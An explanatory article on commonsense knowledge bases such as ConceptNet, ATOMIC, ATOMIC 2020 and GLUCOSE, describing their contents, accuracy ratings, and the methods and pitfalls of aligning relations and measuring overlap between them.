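# Coverage and overlap of commonsense knowledge bases: how ConceptNet, ATOMIC and similar resources are compared, and what their gaps show about machine commonsense

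## What the main commonsense knowledge bases contain

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of statements about everyday life that a computer program can search. The statements cover things nearly every adult knows, such as that bread is often in a pantry, that people wear glasses to see better, and that someone who receives a compliment will probably smile. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have worked on such collections since 1984, when the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc. Later ones include ConceptNet, which began with contributions from volunteers on the internet, and ATOMIC and GLUCOSE, for which paid crowdworkers wrote the statements. Researchers commonly call these collections resources. A resource is hand-built if experts, volunteers or crowdworkers wrote its contents. Other resources consist of statements that software extracted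 from text.

*Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues, 2021) defines commonsense knowledge as information that people typically have and that helps them understand everyday situations. Speakers leave it out because they can assume that their listeners have it too. This follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Writers do the same, so a program that learns from text cannot rely on finding this knowledge there.

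The University of Washington's tutorial slides *Commonsense resources* use a five-sentence story to show what a text can leave unsaid. A grandmother drops her glasses while reading and calls her grandson Tom for help. They hear a loud crack and realise that Tom has stepped on the glasses, and she yells at him to get her a new pair. The story leaves out that glasses improve vision and that the grandmother yells because she is angry. The slides supply this missing knowledge with entries from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Commonsense knowledge bases were built in the hope that a program could look up such unstated facts.

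### The form of an entry

An *entry* is one statement in a resource, such as that a net is used to catch fish. Most resources store an entry as a *triple* of a head, a relation and a tail. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write the statement that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). Here "dog" and "tail" are *nodes*, and HasA is the *relation*, the label for the connection between them. A node can also be a whole phrase, such as "PersonX drinks coffee". Because the same node can appear in many triples, researchers also call these resources knowledge graphs and the triples edges. Each resource has its own list of relations.

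The examples below are about food and eating. Those for ATOMIC 2020, an enlarged version of ATOMIC, come from *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, by its builders, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020). Ilievski and colleagues collected the rest. Quasimodo, in the last row, is a resource that software extracted from the web.

| Resource | Entries about food or eating |
|---|---|
| ConceptNet | (food, CapableOf, go rotten); (eating, UsedFor, nourishment) |
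| ATOMIC | (PersonX bakes bread, xEffect, eat food); (PersonX is eating dinner, xEffect, satisfies hunger) |
| ATOMIC 2020 | (bread, AtLocation, pantry); (bread, MadeUpOf, dough); (bread, ObjectUse, make french toast) |
| GLUCOSE | Someone A makes Something A (that is food) Causes/Enables Someone A eats Something A |
| Quasimodo | (pressure cooker, cook faster, food); (herbivore, eat, plants) |

The two ConceptNet entries describe food and eating in general, without mentioning a person. In ATOMIC, the head of every triple is an event, usually involving a person called PersonX, and the relation xEffect links the event to what then happens to that person. ATOMIC 2020 adds facts about objects. The GLUCOSE entry is a rule with variables that applies to any person and any food. In Quasimodo, almost any verb phrase can be a relation, including "cook faster".

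Some of the content is still similar. For example, (eating, UsedFor, nourishment) and (PersonX is eating dinner, xEffect, satisfies hunger) both express the fact that eating meets a bodily need. But their relations differ and their tails share no words, so a program that compares the triples word for word would treat them as unrelated.

### ConceptNet

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a crowdsourcing project that began in 1999, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Common sense for artificial intelligence*. Volunteers entered everyday facts online, and the first ConceptNet, in 2004, was a parsed version of their entries. Liu (2004) gives its size as 1.6 million assertions. About 1.25 million of these were generic links, which connect two concepts with little detail about how they are related.

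Later versions added much material that volunteers didn't write. Version 5.5 combines Open Mind Common Sense with the online dictionary Wiktionary, the lexical database WordNet, a Japanese dictionary, part of DBPedia (facts from Wikipedia's information boxes), a hierarchy of categories from Cyc, and everyday facts supplied by players of online games. It has over 21 million edges in many languages, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary. Speer and colleagues argue that much of ConceptNet's character still comes from the volunteers and the games, because they supply the more specific relations. PartOf, for example, links a wheel to a car, and UsedFor links a car to driving.

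The balance is similar for English. Hwang and colleagues count 3.4 million English triples in version 5.7 and class 90% of them as taxonomic or lexical. Taxonomic knowledge concerns what kind of thing something is, as in "a mango is a fruit", and lexical knowledge concerns words, such as which are synonyms and which are merely related. The remaining 10%, some 340,000 triples, includes most of what a layperson would call commonsense, such as where things are, what they are for, what they can do and what people want. That is about as many as the 350,000 more specific assertions of 2004, although the two counts define their categories differently.

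Two of ConceptNet's conventions affect any comparison with another resource. First, a node is normally a plain word or phrase with no sense label, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb can share a node. Second, the treatment of inflected words depends on the version. Version 5.4 reduced "driving" and "drive" to one form, so (car, UsedFor, driving) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license) shared a node. Version 5.5 keeps separate nodes for the two words and links them with another triple, (driving, FormOf, drive). The same matching program could therefore give different results on the two versions.

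Many researchers use a subset of ConceptNet instead of the full graph. In 2016 Li and colleagues published a selection of 300,000 triples, the *commonsense subset*, for experiments on filling in missing entries. Hwang and colleagues mean this subset when they write "ConceptNet", unless they specify otherwise, and their accuracy and overlap figures for ConceptNet refer to it. The subset is less than a tenth of the size of the English graph in version 5.7, and three years older.

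Percentages depend heavily on whether "ConceptNet" means the full English graph or a subset without its taxonomic and lexical triples. The full graph includes about three million of these triples, for which ATOMIC has no relation. Counting them would lower the share of ConceptNet's entries that ATOMIC also contains, without changing how much the two resources overlap on daily life. A published figure for "ConceptNet" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version it describes.

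### ATOMIC

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* to collect inferential knowledge about causes, effects, motives, needs and reactions, which ConceptNet largely lacks. They used crowdworkers because of reporting bias, the tendency of text to leave out what everyone knows and over-report the unusual. They argued that extracting the knowledge from text would reduce both its coverage and its quality.

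The questions used to build ATOMIC are about 24,313 common phrases, called *base events*, compiled from stories, books, Google's counts of frequent word sequences and the idioms in Wiktionary. PersonX, PersonY and so on replace the people in these phrases. Where a verb and its object did not occur together often enough, a blank replaces the object, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" would become "drinks ___ in the morning". For events with several people, three workers decided which person each mention referred to, since PersonX breaking PersonX's own arm is a different event from PersonX breaking PersonY's.

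Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then answered questions about each event in their own words. For the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the questions included whether PersonX typically needs to do anything beforehand, what PersonX would likely want to do afterwards, and whether the event affects anybody else. Workers who ticked "yes" to the question about other people then wrote what those people would want to do next. Up to three workers answered for each relation, and each could give up to four answers to allow for different situations. For example, before drinking coffee, PersonX may have needed to brew it or buy it.

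The nine relations fall into two groups. Names with an *x* concern PersonX, and names with an *o* concern others.

| Relation | What the tail gives | Event | Example of a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | PersonX's motive | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | wanted to be helpful |
| xNeed | what PersonX must do first | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | put the coffee in the filter |
| xWant | what PersonX wants next | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | adds cream and sugar |
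| xEffect | what happens to PersonX | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | gets thanked |
| xAttr | how PersonX appears to others | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | helpful |
| xReact | how PersonX feels | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | feels good |
| oReact | how others feel | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | flattered |
| oWant | what others want next | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | to compliment PersonX back |
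| oEffect | what happens to others | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | will smile |

ATOMIC contains 877,108 triples. The tail is another event in 521,334 of them, a mental state in 212,598, and a description of PersonX in 143,176. Because the phrases are freely worded, only 47,356 of the roughly 310,000 nodes occur more than once. Since most phrases appear only once even within ATOMIC, identical phrases are unlikely to appear in another resource.

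To check quality, Sap and colleagues had workers judge answers that other workers had given for a random subset of events. The judges found 86.2% of the answers valid on average. The rate was highest for PersonX's feelings (95.2%) and lowest for descriptions of PersonX (78.4%), which presumably leave more room for opinion.

### ATOMIC 2020

Hwang and colleagues enlarged ATOMIC to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Nine of the relations are the original social ones, seven describe objects and other physical entities, and seven connect events to each other. About two thirds of the triples come from the original ATOMIC, and the team gathered another 34,000 by the same method.

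A further 172,000 come from ConceptNet 5.7, which Hwang and colleagues filtered heavily. They discarded triples to which ConceptNet assigns a low weight, dictionary knowledge such as synonyms, the taxonomic relations IsA and InstanceOf, vague relations such as RelatedTo, and geographical facts like the location of Shenzhen. One of their reasons was that language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, easily supply word associations and category membership. ATOMIC 2020 therefore lacks "a mango is a fruit" because its builders chose to exclude such facts, and the absence is not evidence that people cannot write them down. Because ATOMIC 2020 includes triples from ATOMIC and ConceptNet, it necessarily overlaps with both.

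Only five of the relations keep their exact ConceptNet meanings: AtLocation, CapableOf, HasProperty, Desires and NotDesires. The builders split, merged or renamed the others to fit ATOMIC's structure.

Much of the remainder is new material from crdworkers, mainly for two relations. One of these, ObjectUse, records what people do with everyday objects. Workers saw an event such as "X eats popcorn", named objects it requires, and gave their uses, such as a popcorn bucket for holding popcorn. In a second round, workers came up with unusual but feasible uses, such as wearing the bucket as a hat at a costume party. ObjectUse has 165,590 triples from the two rounds and ConceptNet.

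HinderedBy, with 106,658 triples, records what may prevent someone from reaching a goal. Hwang and colleagues rephrased ATOMIC's events as wishes ("X wants to adopt a cat"), and workers supplied obstacles that were personal (X is allergic to cats), situational (there are no pet stores nearby) or social (the landlord forbids pets). Smaller collections cover what happens before and after an event, which workers wrote as three-sentence stories, and words that fit the blanks in ATOMIC's phrases.

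Before measuring anything, Hwang and colleagues assumed that no hand-built resource would ever have the coverage that language software needs in all situations. This assumption shaped what they collected. More than a complete inventory, they wanted examples from which a language model, which they call COMET, could learn to generate further entries.

### GLUCOSE

*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) criticises both ConceptNet and ATOMIC for lacking context. ConceptNet contains the entry "kill requires eat breakfast", which is hard to make sense of on its own. For "PersonX arrives the next day", ATOMIC lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as motives, and getting time to relax and meeting some friends as effects, but it does not link the vacation to the relaxing or the reunion to the friends. The paper also criticises ATOMIC for centring on people, since it has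 no events without an agent and its relations cannot express an effect on a place or a thing.

GLUCOSE therefore ties each entry to a story. It uses 4,881 stories, each five sentences long and simple enough for children aged five to eight. In one of them, a boy called Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. A worker reads the story and explains one selected sentence along ten causal dimensions. Five cover what comes before the sentence: a causing or enabling event, an emotion or basic drive, a location, a possession, and any other attribute. The other five cover what comes after it: a resulting event, an emotion, a change of location, a change of possession, and any other change.

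Each explanation comes in two versions, a specific statement and a general rule. For the sentence in which Gage turns his bike, the specific statement on the first dimension is that a car turning in front of him caused or enabled him to turn. The general rule replaces the car, the bike and Gage with variables: if Something A turns in front of Something B, which is Someone A's vehicle, then Someone A turns Something B away from Something A. Workers wrote both versions by filling slots for subject, verb, object and preposition on either side of a connective such as Causes/Enables. The result resembles a triple whose head and tail are entire clauses.

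The 371 workers had to pass a test, and an expert reviewed their submissions. They produced about 670,000 annotations, a total that counts each specific statement and its general rule separately. GLUCOSE therefore holds about 335,000 pairs, and a comparison that uses only the general rules can draw on only half the total. Workers filled in an average of 4.5 of the ten dimensions and marked the rest as not applicable.

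Some of the specific statements add little to the story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues examined 100 random samples for each of the two most common dimensions, direct causes and direct results, and found that in roughly a third of them no worker had contributed anything from outside the story. They still count such statements as commonsense knowledge, arguing that the story leaves the causal link between two sentences implicit.

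### Cyc and the resources extracted from text

Unlike all of these, Cyc stores its entries as formulas in a formal logic. According to NYU's *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, a catalogue of such resources, it has 25 million assertions and over 1,000 inference procedures, which derive new statements from existing ones. One sample formula, from a representation of *Romeo and Juliet*, encodes the fact that the apothecary who sells Romeo the poison does not want to be executed.

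Knowledge bases extracted automatically from text can be far larger than ATOMIC or GLUCOSE, because software can process far more text than crowdworkers can write. TransOMCS has 18.48 million triples, extracted from grammatical analyses of sentences on Wikipedia, Yelp, Reddit and other sites. It uses ConceptNet's relations.

Quasimodo comes from search logs and internet forums. It covers properties of objects, human behaviour and general concepts. It has nearly 80,000 different relations, compared with 36 in ConceptNet.

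ASCENT++ is the successor to ASCENT, a resource that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics extracted from web pages. The first public version of ASCENT has 8.9 million assertions. The researchers mapped each assertion to a list of relations adapted from ConceptNet, which makes ASCENT easier to compare than Quasimodo.

ASER (activities, states, events and relations) is the largest. NYU lists it with 194 million activities, states and events and 64 million links of 15 types between them. Like ATOMIC, it concerns events more than objects, but its builders mined it from text.

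### How accurate the entries are

Hwang and colleagues had people judge the accuracy of four of the resources in the same way. They drew 3,000 random triples from each and turned the relations into ordinary English, so that xWant became "as a result, PersonX wants". Three crowdworkers then rated each triple as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, far-fetched or never true, or invalid. A triple was accepted if a majority of the three gave it either of the first two ratings. Workers could also decline to judge a triple on an unfamiliar subject.

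| Resource | Accepted (%) | Rejected (%) | No judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| ConceptNet (commonsense subset) | 88.6 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| ATOMIC | 88.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| TransOMCS | 41.7 | 53.4 | 4.9 |

The three hand-built resources received similar ratings. Hwang and colleagues, who were rating their own resource alongside the others, report that the difference between ATOMIC 2020 and ATOMIC is not statistically significant. Agreement among the workers was also moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so a gap of two or three points deserves little weight. The 88.5% for ATOMIC does not conflict with the 86.2% that Sap and colleagues reported, because the two teams asked different workers different questions.

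The bar for acceptance is low, because a triple passes even if it is true only sometimes, and most of the accepted triples for social knowledge received that rating. The averages also hide large differences between relations. In ConceptNet, 96.3% of UsedFor triples passed, but only 71.9% of PartOf triples did. ObjectUse, the closest relation to UsedFor in ATOMIC 2020, reached 82.3%, probably because workers rejected some of the deliberately odd uses as far-fetched. A popcorn bucket can feasibly be used as a hat, for example, but someone asked whether popcorn buckets are "used for" wearing may well say no.

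TransOMCS had an acceptance rate of 41.7% overall, and even among its top 1% of triples the rate was 65.3%. Its size partly makes up for this, since 41.7% of its 18.48 million triples is about 7.7 million acceptable ones, several times the whole of ATOMIC 2020. But many of these triples are of doubtful value as commonsense. Over 2.2 million triples in TransOMCS have "I", "you", "he", "we" or "they" as their head, and a crowdworker can accept a statement about what "he" does even if it conveys almost nothing about the world.

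### Maintenance and availability in 2026

ConceptNet is still available and in use, but its contents have hardly changed for years. The last release on the project's blog is version 5.8, from May 2020. According to the ConceptNet release notes, it made small changes to the data, including the removal of offensive and obsolete word associations. The English dictionary entries were not updated because the import program could not handle new formatting in the English Wiktionary. In April 2021, Speer (2021) announced her departure from Luminoso, the company behind the recent versions, and wrote that ConceptNet would continue at another address. Anyone can access the ConceptNet (2020) archive of raw data. Researchers still use older versions of the data. For example, *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a September 2026 paper on whether one sentence follows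 from another, uses the English part of version 5.7.

ATOMIC was released as a finished dataset, and nobody adds to it regularly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes it on the *atomic* page of Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Recent edits to that page changed only the description. The institute also includes ATOMIC 2020 in its list of datasets.

Cyc belongs to Cycorp, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells machine reasoning. Lenat died in 2023 (Sowa, 2026, *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*). Outsiders cannot inspect the full resource. Hwang and colleagues wanted to include it in their comparison but gave up because Cycorp had discontinued the research licence and a commercial one cost over a million dollars. ConceptNet still includes a hierarchy of categories from OpenCyc, a part of Cyc that Lenat's team released to the public.

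## Aligning the relations of two resources

Resources use different names for the same relation, so someone has to decide which relations mean the same thing before a program can count the entries that two resources share. This step is called relation alignment. To record that one thing is a kind of another, ConceptNet uses IsA, WordNet uses hypernymy, and Wikidata uses "subclass of". A program that compared these names would find no shared entries, even between entries that link the same two nodes. A program that ignored the relations and compared only the nodes could match an entry with its negation, because ConceptNet has one relation for what people want (Desires) and another for what they don't want (NotDesires).

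A list of equivalent names is not enough to align two resources, because they also divide knowledge up differently. WebChild, which was extracted automatically from the web, has 19 relations for properties such as temperature, shape and colour, while ConceptNet covers all of these with HasProperty (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020, *CSKG*). Some relations also run in opposite directions, so that "an elephant has tusks" in one resource is "a tusk is part of an elephant" in another. Sap and colleagues describe the correspondence between ATOMIC and ConceptNet as "neither one-to-one nor one-to-many", and found no combination of ConceptNet relations that cleanly expresses a person's intent.

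### Mapping relations by hand

To compare the two resources, Sap and colleagues drew up what they called a "best-effort" mapping. They sorted ATOMIC's relations into six groups and listed the ConceptNet relations that might express the same thing as each group. For wants, they listed MotivatedByGoal, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent and CausesDesire. Hwang and colleagues later made a different mapping for ATOMIC 2020. The table compares the two mappings for the nine ConceptNet relations that Sap and colleagues used.

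| ConceptNet relation | Counterparts in ATOMIC (Sap and colleagues) | Counterparts in ATOMIC 2020 (Hwang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CausesDesire | wants, intents | xWant |
| MotivatedByGoal | wants, needs, intents | xIntent, xReason |
| HasPrerequisite | needs | xNeed |
| Entails | needs | none |
| Causes | effects, reactions | Causes, xEffect |
| HasSubevent | wants, effects, intents, reactions | HasSubEvent |
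| HasFirstSubevent | wants, effects, intents | HasSubEvent |
| HasLastSubevent | effects, reactions | HasSubEvent |
| HasProperty | attributes | HasProperty |

The mappings differ because the two teams had different purposes. Sap and colleagues looked for anything in ConceptNet that might match an ATOMIC triple, so they gave most relations several counterparts. Hwang and colleagues imported ConceptNet triples into a new resource, so they had to assign each triple to one relation. Where a relation had two counterparts, its triples had to be sorted individually. For MotivatedByGoal, crowdworkers separated intentions (X walks because X wanted to go home) from other reasons (X walks because the car has broken down).

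Hwang and colleagues also mapped relations about objects, which the original ATOMIC lacks. UsedFor became ObjectUse, and MadeOf and PartOf both became MadeUpOf. They divided HasA between MadeUpOf and HasProperty. They split ReceivesAction, which records what people do to a thing, among four relations.

The choice of mapping determines which triples can match. In the later mapping, no ConceptNet relation corresponds to xAttr, xReact, oReact, oWant or oEffect. These five relations account for about 472,000 of the 924,000 social triples in ATOMIC 2020. Anyone comparing the two resources with that mapping would therefore count these triples, 51% of the social total, as missing from ConceptNet, whatever their wording.

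The earlier mapping is too loose in places. For example, it gives wants and intents the same four counterparts, although an intent comes before an event and a want comes after it. Sap and colleagues still found an overlap of no more than 7% for any of the six groups. Extra counterparts can only add matches, so an overly strict alignment of relations is unlikely to explain the low overlap.

Hwang and colleagues aligned the relations based on their definitions, then checked about 20 random triples for each relation. A check of this size catches gross errors but can easily miss smaller ones. If one triple in ten were misplaced, a sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing no misplaced triples.

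A mapping can also leave out most of a resource. *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021) converts ConceptNet, ATOMIC and GLUCOSE to the relations of ATOMIC 2020. It keeps only Causes and HasSubEvent from ConceptNet, and puts "PersonX" in front of the heads and tails so that they read like ATOMIC's events. An overlap figure based on this conversion would cover only a small part of ConceptNet. The paper converts GLUCOSE using the rules that Mostafazadeh and colleagues had published, and adds three relations (gWant, gReact and gEffect) for GLUCOSE rules whose subject is a thing.

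### Grouping relations by kind of knowledge

Comparing seven resources in pairs would take 21 mappings. A shared list of relations reduces this to one mapping per resource. The Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CSKG), which Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang describe, uses such a list to merge seven resources: ConceptNet, ATOMIC, WordNet, a commonsense subset of Wikidata, Roget's thesaurus, FrameNet (a lexical resource that describes typical situations and the roles in them) and Visual Genome (crowdworkers' descriptions of objects in pictures). The result has 6 million statements and 58 relations, most of them from ConceptNet.

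This simplification discards a lot of detail. Visual Genome has about 42,000 relations, and CSKG reduces them to three. Every link between two objects in a picture becomes LocatedNear, so a boy eating a treat is recorded only as being near it. *Consolidating Commonsense Knowledge* (Ilievski, Szekely and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version that gave these links the vaguer relation RelatedTo. The change turned a large body of unspecific knowledge into spatial knowledge, although the picture descriptions were the same.

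In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski and colleagues surveyed 20 sources and sorted their relations by hand into 13 even broader categories of knowledge, which they call dimensions. The table gives an example of each dimension and the number of triples per resource, in thousands. A dash means that they counted none.

| Dimension | Example | ATOMIC | ConceptNet | WebChild | Roget | Wikidata subset | WordNet | FrameNet |
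|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "foodie" derives from "food" | – | 704 | – | – | 0.5 | 207 | 14 |
| Similarity | food, dish | – | 255 | 343 | 1,023 | 1 | 152 | 0.4 |
| Distinctness | hot, cold | – | 22 | – | 381 | 7 | 4 | – |
| Taxonomic | a beverage is a food | – | 244 | 783 | – | 73 | 89 | 23 |
| Part-whole | sunroof, car | – | 19 | 5,752 | – | 8 | 22 | – |
| Spatial | butter, refrigerator | – | 28 | 660 | – | 0.5 | – | – |
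| Creation | baking creates a cake | – | 0.3 | – | – | 0.2 | – | – |
| Utility | food is for nourishment | – | 69 | 2,843 | – | 2 | – | 1 |
| Desire or goal | people watching a movie want food | 244 | 20 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Quality | ice is cold | 143 | 9 | 6,510 | – | 1 | – | 11 |
| Comparative | a lion is larger than a hyena | – | – | 813 | – | – | – | – |
| Temporal | eating may start with cooking | 346 | 71 | 2,135 | – | 3 | – | 0.6 |
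| Other relations | food, refrigerator | – | 1,969 | 291 | – | 6 | – | 0.7 |

ATOMIC covers only three dimensions: desires and goals, qualities, and temporal knowledge, which includes causes and effects. ConceptNet covers every dimension except one, but 58% of its triples are in the last row of the table, where the relation conveys little more than that two things are connected. Comparative knowledge occurs only in WebChild, and knowledge about how things come into being is scarce in all the resources. WebChild's numbers are large partly because it was extracted automatically, which produced many duplicates and errors.

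These counts set an upper limit on the overlap between two resources, regardless of wording. About 100,000 of ConceptNet's triples, or 3%, fall in the three dimensions that ATOMIC covers. Even if each matched a different ATOMIC triple, they would account for only 14% of the 733,000 ATOMIC triples counted here. Much of the difference between the two resources therefore comes from what their builders set out to collect.

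Ilievski and colleagues then measured how much the overlap between ConceptNet, Roget, Wikidata and WordNet changes when relations are grouped into the 13 dimensions. They matched nodes by label and compared triples first with the CSKG relations, then with the dimensions. Under the dimensions, (food, Synonym, dish) and (food, SimilarTo, dish) both become (food, similarity, dish) and count as the same triple. The percentages below are Jaccard scores, the number of triples found in both resources divided by the number found in at least one.

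| Pair | Shared triples, by relation | Shared triples, by dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet and WordNet | 86,006 (2.14%) | 97,946 (2.60%) |
| ConceptNet and Roget | 57,635 (1.23%) | 73,992 (1.60%) |
| Roget and WordNet | 75,025 (3.55%) | 75,025 (3.93%) |
| ConceptNet and Wikidata | 2,386 (0.07%) | 2,623 (0.08%) |
| WordNet and Wikidata | 1,697 (0.19%) | 1,704 (0.25%) |
| Roget and Wikidata | 299 (0.02%) | 333 (0.02%) |

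The overlap barely rises, and part of the rise doesn't come from new matches. Roget and WordNet share 75,025 triples under both methods. Their overlap percentage rises only because the combined total falls, presumably because triples that differed only in their relation became duplicates. For ConceptNet and WordNet, new matches account for about two thirds of the increase.

The results for individual dimensions vary much more. ConceptNet and WordNet share 73,123 taxonomic triples, three quarters of all the triples they have in common. Their Jaccard score is 15.19% for taxonomic knowledge, the highest in the study, 5.05% for similarity and 4.10% for part-whole knowledge. ConceptNet and Wikidata share 1,888 taxonomic triples but only 14 about utility, one about time and none about qualities.

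ConceptNet incorporates WordNet, so many of the shared triples behind the 15.19% are probably copies and don't show that two groups independently wrote down the same facts. The percentage is also too low for the reported counts of 244,000 taxonomic triples in ConceptNet and 89,000 in WordNet, which would give about 28%. The published figure implies a combined total of 481,000 triples, so the overlap calculation presumably used a larger set from WordNet.

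Ilievski and colleagues left ATOMIC and FrameNet out of this calculation because they expected the triples in those two resources to share extremely little wording with the others, but they didn't test this. Their low percentages therefore apply mostly to dictionaries, a thesaurus and an encyclopedic database, and we can learn little from them about overlap in knowledge of causes, motives and feelings.

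Using the dimensions for ATOMIC would also lose the order of events. Both xNeed and xEffect count as temporal, so brewing coffee before drinking it and brewing coffee as a result of drinking it would become the same triple. Negative relations share a dimension with positive ones too. This matters little for synonyms and categories, but it could produce false matches among triples about people's actions and wishes.

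The boundaries between some dimensions are also uncertain. Ilievski and colleagues turned the triples of CSKG into sentences, used the language model RoBERTa to represent each sentence as a list of numbers, and automatically grouped these representations into 13 clusters. The clusters agreed only weakly with the dimensions, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a sample of 5,000 triples, opposites and similar contrasts made up 92% of one cluster, but two others mixed temporal knowledge with desires and goals. Sap and colleagues had trouble with the same boundary when they matched HasSubevent to both effects and wants.

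### Translating open-ended relations

Neither approach works well for Quasimodo's nearly 80,000 relations. Romero and Razniewski (2023), in *Mapping and Cleaning Open Commonsense Knowledge Bases with Generative Translation*, had people map the 100 most common relations by hand. These covered 82% of the triples in Quasimodo but only 57% of those in ASCENT++. The right counterpart can also depend on the rest of the triple. For example, (fish, live in, the ocean) corresponds to (fish, AtLocation, ocean), but (fish, swim in, the ocean) could become either that same triple or (fish, CapableOf, swim in the ocean).

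Romero and Razniewski therefore trained a language model, GPT-2, to translate whole triples into ConceptNet's format. The model needed examples of corresponding triples, and one of their methods for finding these was a set of rules. A program first reduced words to their basic forms and removed very common ones such as "the". It then paired a triple with one from ConceptNet if the nodes fitted any of four patterns:

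- The heads match and the tails match, as in (fish, live in, ocean) and (fish, AtLocation, ocean).
- The head and tail have changed places, as in (ocean, contain, fish) and (fish, AtLocation, ocean).
- The relation has moved into the tail, as in (fish, swim in, ocean) and (fish, CapableOf, swim in ocean).
- The relation has moved into the tail, and the head and tail have then changed places.

The relation has to move into the tail because ConceptNet has no relation equivalent to "swim in", and the swimming would otherwise be lost. The rules accept any ConceptNet relation between the matching nodes, so some of the pairs are wrong. A second method represented every triple as a list of numbers and paired each one with its nearest neighbour in the other resource. This can match statements that use different words, but it can also match unrelated ones.

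After training, the model produced up to ten translations of each triple. Romero and Razniewski checked how many of about 233,000 ConceptNet triples appeared in the output. The table shows the results with the rule-based examples. A value of 1 equals the number of ConceptNet triples found in the original resource when relations are ignored. That number is 2.54% of ConceptNet for Quasimodo and 1.63% for ASCENT++.

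| Method | Quasimodo | ASCENT++ |
|---|---|---|
| Hand mapping of 100 relations | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Rules that a program derived from the examples | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Model that predicts only the relation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Translation, one output per triple | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| Translation, ten outputs per triple | 2.56 | 3.06 |

Hand mapping kept fewer than a third of the potential matches. Translation found several times as many matches as hand mapping, and its advantage over the model that predicts only the relation was even larger for ConceptNet triples that were not in the training data. But generating ten outputs per triple also produced many other triples, and Quasimodo grew from 5.9 million triples to 33.4 million.

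A value above 1 means that the model generated ConceptNet triples whose nodes don't occur together in the original resource. Sometimes the model legitimately reworded a node, such as changing "nyc" to "new york city". In other cases it added new content, turning (doctor, wear, mask) into (doctor, CapableOf, wear lab coat) and the meaningless (doctor, has_property, as a career) into (doctor, HasProperty, well respected).

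Human judges examined 300 highly ranked Quasimodo triples and the model's first translation of each. They found only 46% to 55% of the translations close enough in meaning to the original, depending on how the researchers had chosen the training examples. They judged 69% to 77% of the translations to be true, compared with 85% of the originals. In a separate test, judges rated how often statements hold on a scale from 0 to 4. Translation raised the average from 2.70 to about 2.9 for Quasimodo and from 2.31 to as much as 2.88 for ASCENT++, while ConceptNet scored 3.18.

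Translation can therefore produce a more useful resource and still be a poor way to measure overlap. The model learned from ConceptNet, so it tends to generate triples that resemble ConceptNet's, and some matches come from the model rather than the resource being compared. Anyone using this method to compare resources should check that each matching translation keeps the original meaning.

Newer systems use larger language models and often give them a narrower task. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes an approach in which a model extracts triples freely, defines their relations and then standardises those relations. In *AutoOntic* (2026), a program groups similar relation phrases, and a language model decides whether to merge or split each group. *LEC-KG* (2026), a system tested on texts about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, gives the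 model a triple, its source text and the permitted relations. The model picks the closest relation, and if it finds that none fits, the system discards the triple.

The option to answer "none" avoids the forced translations that Romero and Razniewski's model produced. But the discarded triples should still count as unmatched when overlap is calculated, because leaving them out would raise the percentage. People also still have to validate automatically generated matches in practice, as *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) notes for the related task of matching database fields.

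### Signs of a bad alignment

A relation with no counterpart in the other resource is the easiest problem to spot. None of its triples can match, so a comparison should count them separately from triples that could have matched but didn't. ATOMIC's oReact is an example under the mapping of Hwang and colleagues, as is every comparative relation in WebChild. An overlap of exactly zero for one relation, when the others are higher, is a reason to check the mapping before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

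A mapping that is too loose is harder to notice because it produces matches rather than failures. One way to detect it is to count the matches from each pair of relations and read a sample from each. If many matches between wants and HasSubevent described steps in an activity rather than anyone's wishes, that pair should be removed from the mapping. Reporting the overlap with and without the doubtful pairs would show how much of the overlap depends on them.

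Sometimes a relation is hard to align because it mixes two kinds of knowledge. ConceptNet's AtLocation covers both butter in a refrigerator and Boston in Massachusetts, and Ilievski and colleagues note that some of its triples express part-whole knowledge. They still assigned each relation to a single dimension, so a part-whole triple under AtLocation could not match the same fact under PartOf.

Putting the triples into plain English, as Hwang and colleagues did for their accuracy ratings, can expose relations that mix different meanings. Workers accepted 88.1% of ConceptNet's MadeOf triples but only 75.4% of those under MadeUpOf, which combines MadeOf, PartOf and some of HasA. "Made up of" suits the eggs in a cake, but it may sound wrong for other things that an object has. By contrast, workers accepted 96.9% of the triples under the relation that merges ConceptNet's three subevent relations.

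## Deciding when two differently worded entries match

After aligning the relations, anyone comparing two resources still has to decide which entries mean the same thing. This is hard to automate. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that no program can compute the precise overlap between GLUCOSE and ConceptNet or ATOMIC, because all three consist mostly of natural language. Every published overlap figure therefore depends on a matching rule used in place of reading the entries. Loosening the rule catches more paraphrases but also accepts more entries with different meanings.

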